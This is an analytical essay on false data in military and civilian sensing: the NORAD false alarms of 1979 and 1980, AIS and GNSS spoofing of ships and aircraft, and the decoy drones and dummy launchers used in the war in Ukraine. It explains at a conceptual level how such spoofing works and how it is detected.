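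Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memorandum for President Carter, which Odom forwarded within the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). NORAD's operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they started the procedures for a real one. Within sixty seconds, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars and warning satellites were working normally and had detected no missiles or launches. Brown wrote that an emergency conference judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm.

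The officers could make this comparison because the warning system sent them data by two routes. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators on further false alerts the following year, explains the arrangement. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars track the missile itself. The satellites and one type of radar sent their data straight to all four main command posts, and NORAD also sent each post its own analysis. A duty officer therefore had two displays of a submarine-launched attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD, so the remaining posts had no separate view of it.

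Suppose, to use invented numbers, that NORAD's display alone had made a real attack an even bet, and that working satellites would miss an attack of that size one time in a thousand. If the satellites showed nothing, the odds of a real attack would fall from 1 to 1 to about 1 to 1,000. But if the satellite data had reached the officers only through the computer that was displaying the test, a satellite screen full of missiles would have added no evidence of an attack. The satellites' separate wiring mattered as much as the quality of the sensors, although even separate sensors can share a weakness.

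Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring overall, but he was defending a system for which he was responsible, and other records are less reassuring. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The former CIA director Robert Gates wrote in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that the national security adviser was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned that other warning systems had reported no launches. According to another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an attack was under way, which seems inconsistent with Brown's six minutes. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that a Soviet missile test at the same time could have made the outcome more dangerous, since the satellites would then have detected real launches.

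### Accidental and deliberate false data

In June 1980 a faulty chip at NORAD produced two more false attack warnings by randomly putting the digit 2 where messages should have shown zero missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that officers dismissed the first within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different figures.

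An enemy injecting false data could avoid two of these mistakes by sending every post the same believable sequence. The 1979 scenario came closer to that because it was written to represent an attack. Comparing the data with the sensors exposed the falsehood in both cases, and would probably expose a deliberate one too, unless the enemy had also gained access to the direct lines.

The Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility so that nobody would run tests on the live system again. NORAD added a display of what it was transmitting to the other command posts, which it had previously been unable to see. Strategic Air Command had been alerting its bomber crews at any indication of attack. It now told its duty officer to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting them, under most conditions. The two senators still wondered whether the officers could have handled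 a real attack that came while they were looking for the source of false data.

When screens showed missiles in 1979 and 1980, people telephoned to check. If Israel did put false data into Syria's network, the purpose was presumably to prevent the screens from showing an attack. NORAD's routine messages could have hidden an attack in the same way before the changes. NORAD sent them constantly to confirm that the lines were working, with zeros in the spaces for attacking missiles. A false zero would have looked exactly like a true one, so an officer could have detected it only by checking the direct feed when nothing seemed wrong.

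## Ships and aircraft reported where they were not

NORAD's radars and satellites measured where missiles were. Ships and airliners also broadcast their own positions, and much civilian traffic monitoring consists of collecting these broadcasts. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and on vessels of more than 300 gross tons. Each AIS message gives the ship's identity number, position, speed and course, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick it up. Aircraft broadcast much the same information over ADS-B. In both systems, the position normally comes from the vehicle's own receiver for satellite navigation systems (GNSS) such as GPS and Galileo.

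A reported position can be false because someone fabricated the message, or because a transmitter that was working normally sent a position from a spoofed GNSS receiver. Both look the same on a map, but detecting them requires different checks.

### Warships that had not left port

In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, examined naval ships' AIS tracks that other evidence contradicted. The false messages shared small peculiarities in their data that genuine messages from the same ships lacked. He searched for the same pattern elsewhere and found suspect tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels. He confirmed that the positions were false for 15 of these vessels, from seven countries. The evidence that the other tracks are false is weaker because it depends on their resemblance to the confirmed fakes. The search would also miss tracks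 forged by a different method.

Bergman also compared signals received on shore with signals received by satellite. A ship's AIS transmission spreads in all directions, so a satellite passing overhead should sometimes pick up signals from a ship that coastal stations also detect. The false tracks appeared in the shore data without matching satellite receptions. One missing reception is weak evidence, since satellites lose many messages in crowded waters. But if a satellite normally received one message in ten, and missed each one independently, the chance that it would miss 50 in a row would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

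The comparison suggests that no ship was transmitting from those positions, but it does not show how the messages got into the shore data. Somebody could have broadcast them weakly near a coastal receiver (spoofing). Public tracking sites also collect messages over the internet from many privately run stations, so somebody could have submitted them that way without using a radio (data injection).

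The best-known case came in June 2021, when the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen were visiting Odesa. AIS showed both leaving during the night and approaching Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea, while live harbour cameras showed them still at their moorings. A few days later Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. Anyone who had seen only the AIS record could have taken the real voyage for a second provocation.

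Nobody has established who produced the tracks. Suspicion fell on Russia, which could have used them to portray NATO ships as aggressors, but this shows only a possible motive. The shared pattern suggests a common tool or method but doesn't identify who used it.

Warships are easy to fake because they often switch AIS off, so there may be no genuine track to contradict the false one. An invented merchant ship is easier to check. On 22 November 2026, a supertanker called Khat Shekan, "Line Breaker" in Persian, appeared on MarineTraffic and some other tracking sites, and by the next day it seemed to have passed the US naval blockade of Iran. Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reported that the ship had no International Maritime Organization number, which a vessel keeps for life, and no voyages before 22 November. Several other tracking services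 did not show it, and MarineTraffic concluded that the signal was false. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) also cites a secondhand report that satellite images showed no ship making the reported movements.

Analysts told Bloomberg that Tehran might be sending a message, but nobody has traced this signal either. The registry check worked because the forger had invented a ship. It would have been less useful against a borrowed identity. According to Bloomberg, tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil had often taken the identities of demolished ships, which do have numbers and histories.

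Some crews falsify the position of their own ship. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes the sanctioned tanker Hyperion, whose AIS reported inland positions near Vladivostok during voyages to China. Other ships on the same route at the same time reported normally, so the cause was probably on board. Switching AIS off would have been simpler, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign. The deception was aimed at distant regulators and commodity trackers who, unlike a harbour pilot, could not see the ship.

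### Honest transmitters in the Gulf

In the second kind of falsehood, a transmitter on land or in the air sends imitation satellite signals stronger than the real ones. A ship's receiver calculates a false position from them and passes it to the AIS equipment, which broadcasts it under the ship's true identity. The crew did not cause the error and may be unaware of it.

Within a day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, nearby ships appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). A tanker shown at an airport has almost certainly received false signals. News reports usually call this jamming, but jamming alone would leave a gap in the ship's track.

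The false ship positions were probably a side effect of false signals sent deliberately to divert drones. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, that neighbouring states had most likely switched on defences against Iranian drones, while Iran was trying to deny use of the Strait of Hormuz. Todd Humphreys similarly suggested, in the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, that Gulf states would accept disruption to their own air and sea traffic to divert drones.

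Most of the published counts come from companies that sell ship-tracking services, including Windward and Pole Star Global. The figures in Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* come from Lloyd's List Intelligence, a data business under the same ownership as the newspaper. Pole Star published its count in a press release, *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*, which recommends cross-checking AIS against other sources of position data. UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British naval office that takes reports from merchant ships, published official figures in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026).

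| Who counted | Count | Period in 2026 | Sells tracking services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windward | nearly 1,100 ships | first 24 hours of the war | yes |
| Lloyd's List | 655 cargo ships, 1,735 events | first days of the war | yes |
| Windward | more than 1,650 ships | 7 March | yes |
| Pole Star Global | 231 of 3,396 ships | from 5 March | yes |
| UKMTO | 618 reports from ships | year to late August, including the Red Sea | no |

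These figures measure different things. For the first day of the war, Lloyd's List gives 276 ships, a quarter of Windward's total. Lloyd's List counted only cargo ships appearing off ports in the United Arab Emirates, while Windward's total also covered Qatari, Omani and Iranian waters. The companies benefit from reporting large numbers, but they also have data that few others can match. Their figures are good evidence that hundreds of ships reported false or disrupted positions, but they do not reliably establish the exact number.

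The number of anomalies also depends on how an anomaly is defined. UKMTO (2025) counted commercial ships of more than 1,000 gross tons that appeared to travel faster than 25 knots, and acknowledged that misreporting could produce such speeds. A fast container ship might come close to that limit without any interference, and the count would miss a ship whose reported position shifted slowly. Crews' reports can undercount interference because someone has to notice the problem and choose to report it. In late August 2026, UKMTO had 24 such reports from the previous 30 days, compared with 26,358 anomalous AIS positions from the previous seven days.

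People also introduce errors when they repeat figures. UA.News' *Captains urged to navigate without GPS amid Iran-linked jamming* reports testimony to British parliamentary hearings that jamming affected an average of 970 ships a day in the strait in June 2026. Windward had published an average of 972 ships a day for 15–18 June 2025, during an earlier crisis. The later figure is probably the earlier one with the wrong year.

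Some of the false tracks looked like normal navigation. On 10 March, ships off Ras Al Khaimah, in the United Arab Emirates, appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that MarineTraffic found the tracks conflicted with the ships' reported headings. An AIS message gives the direction the ship is moving, which comes from GNSS, and the direction its bow points, which normally comes from a compass. False satellite signals change the reported direction of movement but not the compass reading. A current or strong wind can also make the two differ by pushing a ship sideways, but it is unlikely to push many ships along the same straight line.

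### The Baltic and the search for spoofing worldwide

Ships in the Baltic have had similar trouble for longer. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) used AIS reports collected from shore stations between December 2025 and February 2026. The software looks for a ship whose reported position jumps further and faster than a ship could travel. It keeps the event only if another ship's position jumps from the same area, typically about 10 kilometres in radius, to within about 10 metres of the same destination. Receivers that lock on to the same false signal should calculate nearly the same position, but unrelated faults on two ships would hardly ever produce such a match.

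The software found frequent events around Kaliningrad and St Petersburg. Several ships sailing east reported normal positions until they had passed the Danish island of Bornholm, then reported positions near Kaliningrad. Their false tracks often formed smooth circles shared by several ships. Near Haifa, by contrast, single ships traced irregular circles, which Winkel and colleagues took to be real manoeuvres or fishing. They also say that spoofers may design some tracks to resemble ordinary ship movements.

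The software also flags many events around Amsterdam every day that probably come from faults in the data. It found an area of about 25 by 50 kilometres near St Petersburg with no reported positions for three days. Winkel and colleagues could not tell whether interference or poor reception had caused the gap, and write that AIS alone cannot show who is responsible.

Aircraft are affected too. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden told the International Civil Aviation Organization that GNSS interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in the region in the first four months of 2025. This is a government count and it covers jamming as well as spoofing, so it does not mean that 123,000 aircraft broadcast false positions. An ADS-B message includes the aircraft's own estimate of how accurate its position is. Jamming makes that estimate worse, which lets outsiders map the interference,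 but a receiver that has accepted a false signal may still rate its position as accurate. (False positions can also set off cockpit warnings, and some pilots have learned to distrust them.)

Over land, a network of ground stations can check an aircraft's position without relying on the position in its broadcast. The broadcast reaches each station at a slightly different time, and the differences show where the transmitter is. This works equally well whether the aircraft is invented or is real but has a spoofed navigation receiver. Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology point out that the method needs a dense network of receivers, which does not exist at sea.

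Instead they looked for impossible movement in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels, collected between late November 2024 and early February 2025. For each vessel, the software predicts the next position by assuming that speed and heading stay the same:

predicted position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

The software marks a report as anomalous if it puts the ship more than 5 kilometres from its predicted position, implies a speed above 60 knots, or puts the ship on land. An episode begins only when at least 70 percent of the reports in a 30-minute window are anomalous. The software then draws a line between the last normal position before the episode and the first one after it. It marks a zone where lines from different ships cross close together and at overlapping times.

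The study found 17,936 episodes involving 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7 percent of the total, and 31 persistent zones. Raymaker and colleagues consider the evidence for spoofing strong in 22 of the zones. Outside reports support 13 of the 22, including zones in the Black Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. For the other nine, the evidence is the shape or timing of the false tracks.

To test for false alarms, the team ran the software on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged a median of less than 0.1 percent of vessels, and no more than 1 percent in any port. Ships in a typical zone sailed under about 30 different flags, so it is unlikely that their owners had agreed to falsify their positions.

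The most convincing result concerns the MSC Antonia, a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Before the grounding, its AIS track had jumped to a false straight line. In January, the bulk carrier Charmous and at least 11 other vessels nearby had shown the same kind of displacement. The January and May tracks followed the same latitude to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre. A single source that kept operating, or came back, explains this match far better than coincidence does.

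The evidence for a spoofing zone in the Gulf of Mexico is weaker. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships there appeared to jump at the same time, either north–south or east–west, some over thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues treat the uniform directions as evidence of spoofing. Winkel and colleagues discard such jumps because an error in decoding only the latitude or only the longitude would also move a ship along one axis. The Georgia Tech team found the same event in public US data, which makes a fault confined to its commercial supplier less likely but does not rule out an error at the receiving stations.

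Raymaker and colleagues call their total a lower bound because the software misses displacements below 5 kilometres, episodes under half an hour and attacks on a single ship. But the number of genuine spoofing zones could be lower than 22 if some of the nine without outside support have another cause. Raymaker and colleagues also claim that the Hormuz zone had predictive value because it appeared more than a year before the war. A single zone, picked from 31 after it had become a battlefield, is weak evidence of predictive value.

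### When the observer is in the wrong place

A deceived receiver also affects what its owner reports about everyone else. To place an object on a shared map, a ship adds the distance and direction measured by its radar to its own position:

reported target position = own reported position + measured distance and direction

If a ship's radar measurement is correct, the error in the target's reported position equals the error in the ship's own. Suppose a patrol ship detects a tanker 10 kilometres to its north, but its GNSS receiver places the patrol ship 8 kilometres too far east. The patrol ship will report the tanker 8 kilometres too far east as well. A second ship with an accurate receiver reports the same tanker correctly, and a command centre that combines the two reports may show two tankers. If another vessel is at the false position, the centre may attach the report to that vessel.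 Artillery observers in the Second World War caused the same error when they misreported their own positions.

The patrol ship can still avoid a collision, because its radar correctly shows the tanker's position relative to the ship. The error matters once somebody else uses the coordinates, for example to send a boat or aim a missile.

False GNSS signals can corrupt time as well as position, because ships also use GNSS to set their clocks and help regulate radar equipment, as the Texas laboratory notes. A clock that is two seconds wrong misplaces an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second by 500 metres, even if the radar measured its position perfectly. In October 2025 the Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval body that advises merchant ships, reported interference with electronic charts, radar plotting, AIS and distress radios, all of which drew positions from GPS, Galileo and the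 Russian system GLONASS (JMIC (2025)).

A navigator can use the ship's own radar to detect a false position. An error in the ship's position shifts the radar echoes of lighthouses and headlands on the chart by the same amount as those of tankers, but lighthouses and headlands have fixed, charted positions. If a lighthouse's echo appears 8 kilometres from its charted position, the navigator knows that the ship's own position is wrong by 8 kilometres.

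### Authentication and its limits

Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin. Galileo, the European system, now provides such proof free of charge through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, which the European Union declared operational on 24 July 2025. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short code, and some seconds later reveals the key needed to check that code. A forger cannot calculate valid codes for invented data before the key is public. The receiver must support the service and needs a roughly accurate clock, so that it can reject anything sent after the key was released.

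A receiver that rejects false signals may be left without a position, but this is still an improvement because the crew then know that something is wrong. Authentication does not protect against jamming, however, or stop somebody from inventing an AIS message, since AIS does not pass on any proof from the satellites.

It also fails to stop every delayed rebroadcast of genuine signals. A receiver works out its position from the time each signal takes to arrive. For each satellite i it measures an apparent distance

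ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the error in the receiver's clock. Signals from four satellites are enough to solve for the three coordinates of x and for b. Now suppose that an antenna at another place, a, picks up the real signals and retransmits them. The ship's receiver measures

ρᵢ = |a − sᵢ| + c·(b + d)

where d is the extra time spent in the relay and on the way from the relay to the ship. Since d is the same for every satellite, the receiver treats it as a clock error and calculates a as its own position. The navigation data and the codes are genuine and pass every check.

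Authentication proves who composed a satellite's message, but a receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive. A relay 30 kilometres away delays them by about 100 microseconds, which is far too short for a rule that works in seconds to detect, though a receiver with a very stable clock might notice the sudden change. Delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount is harder but gives the attacker a wider choice of false positions.

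Antennas that can control their reception pattern can help with this, because real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while those from a single relay all come from one direction. BIMCO's *Safe Management of Vessel Transit through the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), guidance from a shipowners' association and other industry bodies, recommends considering these antennas because they resist both jamming and spoofing.

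Inertial navigation uses no radio signals, so an outside transmitter cannot deceive it directly. It measures acceleration and rotation to calculate movement since the last known position, but its small errors accumulate. A good unit might drift by about one nautical mile an hour. Lloyd's List found that interference events typically lasted three to four hours, after which such a unit could be off by about 5 to 7 kilometres. That is accurate enough to reveal a false jump to an airport, but not to navigate a narrow channel.

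Many systems also use GNSS to correct inertial drift, and an attacker can exploit this by moving the false position away slowly enough that each correction looks like ordinary drift. The inertial estimate then follows the false position. Le and Le's simulated radar spoofing worked the same way. The inertial unit remains an independent check only if somebody keeps an estimate from it that GNSS has not corrected.

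Most of BIMCO's recommendations are older methods. It advises crews to plan for having no usable GNSS during the whole passage, estimate their position continuously from speed and heading, and use radar to measure distances and bearings to fixed objects on shore. For a distant observer, the nearest equivalent is satellite imagery. An image can show that no tanker is where AIS reports one, if it covers the right place at the right time. Images are less useful for proving identity, because two tankers of the same class look much alike from above.

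### Who relies on these broadcasts in wartime

Warships do not depend on AIS in a war. A captain can switch off the ship's own transmitter and use radar, lookouts and encrypted links, and military aircraft have coded transponders that civilian ones lack. A false AIS track would probably not convince a destroyer's crew that a ship was there when they could see only empty sea. But the false track of HMS Defender could still mislead governments, journalists and the public, who could all see it.

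Naval organisations use these broadcasts too. In April 2026 the Joint Maritime Information Center used AIS to estimate traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. It reported eight transits on 9 April, two on the 10th and four on the 11th, compared with a historical average of about 138 a day (JMIC (2026)). Such a count misses every ship that has switched off AIS. By late August UKMTO was adding evidence of these ships from other sources, and it reported 204 full transits in a week. Its breakdown of ships visible on AIS covered only about 60, nine of which it marked as using false flags.

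Governments also buy commercial data. Spire Global, which supplied data for the Georgia Tech study, collects AIS signals by satellite, and national authorities use its feed in their operations. UKMTO uses commercial AIS data for its reports. False data can therefore reach an official assessment through a supplier, even if the navy concerned would never navigate by AIS.

Commercial intelligence firms and energy analysts depend on it more heavily. Schuler reports that spoofing could make tankers appear to cross the strait or call at a port when they had done neither, and that the analytics firm Kpler had introduced extra monitoring to filter out false crossings. Filtering too loosely counts oil shipments that never happened, but filtering too strictly may remove a ship that really has run the blockade.

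Merchant crews are also exposed because they use AIS to avoid collisions. BIMCO warns that attackers have placed fake AIS echoes near ships' intended courses to make them turn or slow down. It tells crews to give priority to what they can see and what their radar detects. AIS may also help attackers find ships. Masters who switch it off for that reason are asked to report their ship's position to UKMTO and the US Navy every two hours.

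The Khat Shekan's signal appeared when a mistaken report could have had serious consequences. According to FleetLeaks, Donald Trump told Fox News a day later that any Iranian ship trying to break the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea". American crews on the blockade line could look for the tanker themselves, but officials in Washington who had only the tracking sites would have needed someone to check the registry first.

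## Decoys and false radar targets in the war in Ukraine

A decoy is a real object, so a radar detects it and a second radar confirms the detection, whereas a false AIS track shows a ship where a radar would find nothing. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used decoys, Russia mostly in the air and Ukraine on the ground.

Russia's standard long-range attack drone is the Iranian-designed Shahed, a propeller-driven aircraft that usually carries 50 kilograms of explosive. Cheaper drones began to fly alongside it in late July 2024, according to *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The two main types are the Gerbera, made partly of plywood and foam, and the Parodiya ("parody").

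*Operation False Target*, a November 2024 Associated Press investigation, takes its title from the Russian codename for the decoy plan. An anonymous person familiar with Russian drone production said the aim was to leave Ukrainians unsure whether they faced a deadly weapon or "essentially a foam toy". The Russian newspaper Izvestia similarly said the decoys were meant to make Ukraine waste ammunition before the armed drones came. Ukraine has also recovered wreckage from the decoys, so their use is well documented, but their number and effect are less certain.

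### Why the radar is not at fault

When Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, took apart a Parodiya, it found a Luneburg lens, as Litnarovych and Frolova, in *Inside Russia's Parodiya Decoy Drone*, report. This is a sphere whose layers bend radio waves by different amounts. A radar wave entering one side converges on the far side, reflects there and leaves in the direction it came from. An ordinary airframe scatters most of the energy elsewhere. The strength of the echo follows the rule

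echo power ∝ σ ÷ r⁴

where r is the distance and σ, the radar cross-section, is how large the object appears to the radar. The lens raises σ without enlarging the drone. On a radar screen, the Parodiya therefore looks like the much larger Shahed, according to Ukrainian News.

The radar measures the drone's distance, speed and echo strength correctly. The mistake is to infer from a Shahed-like echo that the drone carries a warhead. That inference was sound when only Shaheds flew this way and returned such an echo. No air-defence radar detects explosives, and Russia can reproduce the properties that radar does detect with a decoy, for a fraction of the price of a weapon. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, told the Associated Press that a drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude.

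If armed drones and decoys look the same on radar, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a detection gives no evidence about whether a drone is armed. The probability that it is armed is then just the armed share of the swarm, however well the radar detects drones.

### False targets made by a repeater

A device called a repeater jammer can produce an echo with no object at all. (Despite its name, it spoofs the radar.) A radar calculates distance from the time t between sending a pulse and receiving the echo:

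distance = c·t ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the pulse's journey out and back. The repeater records the pulse and sends back a copy after a short delay, d. The radar calculates c·(t + d) ÷ 2 and shows a target c·d ÷ 2 farther away than the repeater. A delay of one microsecond adds 150 metres. The repeater can also give the target a false speed by shifting the copy's frequency. Calatrava and colleagues attribute the technique's improvement to digital memories introduced in the 1990s, which can store a pulse and replay it almost perfectly.

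Two radars in different places can expose a simple repeater. Each radar shows the false target behind the repeater on its own line of sight, so the two positions differ. A flying decoy passes this test because it is where both radars show it. Published descriptions of the Gerbera and Parodiya mention reflectors, cameras and warheads rather than repeaters, so the well-documented false targets over Ukraine are solid objects.

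### How many of the drones are decoys

Most estimates are based on Ukrainian military counts. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) used these counts, as did the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. Ihnat gave his own estimate in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. The Washington Times (2024) reported a British estimate, and Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reported one by Clément Molin, a student who analyses open sources. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* covers only large attacks.

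| Period | Decoy share | Who supplied the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | more than half | anonymous production source and a Ukrainian electronics expert | Associated Press |
| November 2024 | up to 60% | British officials | The Washington Times |
| October 2025 | about 40% | Ukrainian Air Force | Ukrinform |
| December 2025 | 40% (2,066 of 5,131) | Ukrainian counts | Anokhin |
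| December 2025 | 38% | Ukrainian counts | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | at most 34% (2,248 of 6,583) | Ukrainian counts | Institute for Science and International Security |
| May 2026 | 30–40% | Clément Molin | Militarnyi |
| 2026, large attacks | 35–40% | Frontliner | Frontliner |

The April figure is a maximum because it includes every drone that was not a Shahed-type weapon from one factory, and some of those may have been armed. Ihnat said in 2024 that his force could not identify a drone in flight, yet it later published separate totals for armed drones and decoys. It presumably bases the split on wreckage and what crews see at close range, which would make the split less reliable than the total.

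In the latest figures, for October 2026, Ihnat counted more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 with propellers, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's count of strike drones alone. Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473, including 89 percent of the ordinary propeller-driven ones and 66 percent of the jet-powered ones. These figures imply that about 2,550 of the strike drones had propellers, which leaves some 2,200 other propeller drones, presumably mostly decoys. They would be a quarter of all drones launched and 46 percent of those with propellers. The estimate assumes that the two offices counted the same launches.

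### The price of shooting and the price of holding fire

Frontliner reports that a Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000 and, citing open sources, that a Shahed costs $50,000 to $70,000. In a hypothetical swarm of 60 Shaheds and 40 Gerberas, the Shaheds would cost $3 million at $50,000 each, and the decoys would add $100,000 at $2,500 each. Adding the decoys would raise Russia's costs by about 3 percent and the number of targets Ukraine faces by 67 percent.

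In the last full week of November 2026, Ukraine stopped 91 percent of ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas combined, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. If each drone Ukraine engages has a 91 percent chance of being stopped, engaging all 100 would let through about five armed drones carrying 270 kilograms of explosive. Ignoring half of them at random to save interceptors would let through about 33 armed drones carrying some 1,600 kilograms.

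The same comparison in money is that engaging a drone pays when

p × s × L > C

If a drone has a 60 percent chance of being armed and an interceptor has a 91 percent chance of stopping it, even an interceptor as expensive as a Shahed, at $50,000, is worth using when an armed drone would otherwise do more than about $92,000 of damage. Without decoys, the threshold would be $55,000. The decoys raise it by two-thirds, but a hit on a power station or a block of flats could easily cost far more than either amount. If the damage were $1 million (an invented figure), ignoring a drone would make sense only when fewer than 6 percent of the swarm were armed.

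The decoys work even though the Ukrainians know about them. The 1944 deception depended on the German staff continuing to believe their agents, but a Ukrainian crew can know the exact proportion of decoys and still have to fire at foam drones, because they can't tell from the proportion which drones are armed. (Whether a crew that guesses correctly that a drone is armed knows that it is armed is a separate question.) If Ukraine started ignoring one kind of drone, Russia could put warheads on it.

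Ukraine has an acute shortage of interceptors, according to Welsch (2026) in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, but the calculation assumes it can always buy more. The Associated Press found that Russia often sends more powerful missiles just behind the drones. The main loss from firing a scarce interceptor at a decoy is therefore the damage later done by a weapon it could have stopped. By Welsch's figures, a Patriot interceptor costs ten times as much as a Banderol, a jet-powered Russian weapon between a drone and a cruise missile, so spending one on a Gerbera would be a bad trade under almost any assumptions.

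Ukraine has responded mainly by lowering the cost of each engagement, C, using helicopters, mobile gun crews, electronic interference and small interceptor drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) credits the interceptor drones with destroying more than 3,500 Russian drones by May 2026. These cheaper methods do not solve the problem of distinguishing decoys from real threats.

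Ukraine's published totals don't show how much of this effort goes toward stopping decoys. If the share of decoys was the same in that week of November as in October, Ukraine stopped roughly 330 decoys in seven days, some of them by electronic interference, which doesn't use up interceptors.

It is harder to tell whether the decoys help armed drones get through. Ukrainian News reported an assessment that they work much less well than Moscow had hoped, but the assessment relied on data from the Ukrainian Air Force, which has an interest in that conclusion. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* reports that Ukraine's interception rate fell in early 2025, when Russia was combining swarms, radar decoys and higher flight paths. Because these three changes coincided, the rate alone cannot show how much the decoys contributed.

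### Wooden rocket launchers

Ukraine's best-known decoys imitated HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launchers that Ukraine received in 2022. On 30 August that year the Washington Post reported, as summarised in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, that Ukraine had built wooden copies that Russian drone operators could not distinguish from real launchers. The drones passed the copies' locations to ships in the Black Sea, and within a few weeks the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles. Ukraine then built more. The drones' cameras were working properly and recorded the shape and colour of a launcher. The copies needed no patterns designed to mislead image-recognition software, because they fooled people.

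The figure of ten missiles comes from one anonymous Ukrainian official, whose side had a strong motive to publicize a success, and the many retellings add no evidence. Some indirect support comes from a US diplomat, quoted by Promote Ukraine, who said that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Destroyed decoys would explain that, but so would ordinary exaggeration. The use of decoys is therefore credible, but nobody outside Ukraine has confirmed the number of missiles.

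The War Zone's *Ukraine Situation Report* put the number of real launchers at the front at 16. Their crews had good reason to hide them, while decoys were meant to be seen. Suppose that Ukraine had also put out 16 decoys, and that on a given day a drone spotted one in ten of the real launchers and half the decoys. On average, it would see 1.6 real launchers and 8 decoys, so 83 percent of its sightings would be false. An analyst who knew that half of the apparent launchers were decoys, and assumed that half the sightings were false, would trust the sightings too much.

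### Telling them apart, and Russia's replies

Movement helps distinguish weapons from decoys when it is expensive to imitate. A wooden launcher can't drive off or fire a rocket, so watching it for longer should expose it, though a real launcher also spends much of its time parked. In the air, the Gerbera and Parodiya copy the Shahed's flight pattern, according to Espreso, but they can't match the newer jet-powered Shaheds, which reach 600 kilometres per hour. A fast track is therefore good evidence of a weapon. A decoy that fast would also need a jet engine and would lose much of its price advantage. But identifying a drone correctly is not enough to stop it. In that same November week, Ukraine stopped only 77 percent of the jet-powered ones.

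There is less evidence that decoys can imitate heat and sound. According to an analysis quoted by Espreso, new decoys can imitate both, but it gives no measurements of how often they succeed. Viewing a target from several angles exposes a repeater, as explained above, and might also expose a Luneburg lens. The lens sends the radar wave back towards its source, so a separate receiver well off to one side should pick up little of the extra echo. This is an inference from the geometry, not a reported result from the war.

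People watching a drone through a camera recognise its type better than radar does. Most of Ukraine's interception methods require an operator or a camera to see the target, Ihnat told RBC-Ukraine, and they are less successful in fog and cloud. But people see the drone late, often when the interceptor is already in the air, and they see only its outside. One Ukrainian soldier who had shot down about a dozen drones told the Associated Press that one of them was full of rags and foam. He said he could not have known beforehand "because everything is inside the drone".

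Russia has also used decoys to fool human observers. In late 2025 it began fitting some Shaheds with a real air-to-air missile, which endangered the aircraft that hunt them. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Russia later fitted others with mock-ups. Serhii Beskrestnov, the electronics expert who had estimated the decoy share in 2024, expected many units to chase such an "important" target at once. Crews had reason to fear the mock-ups only because some Shaheds carried real missiles.

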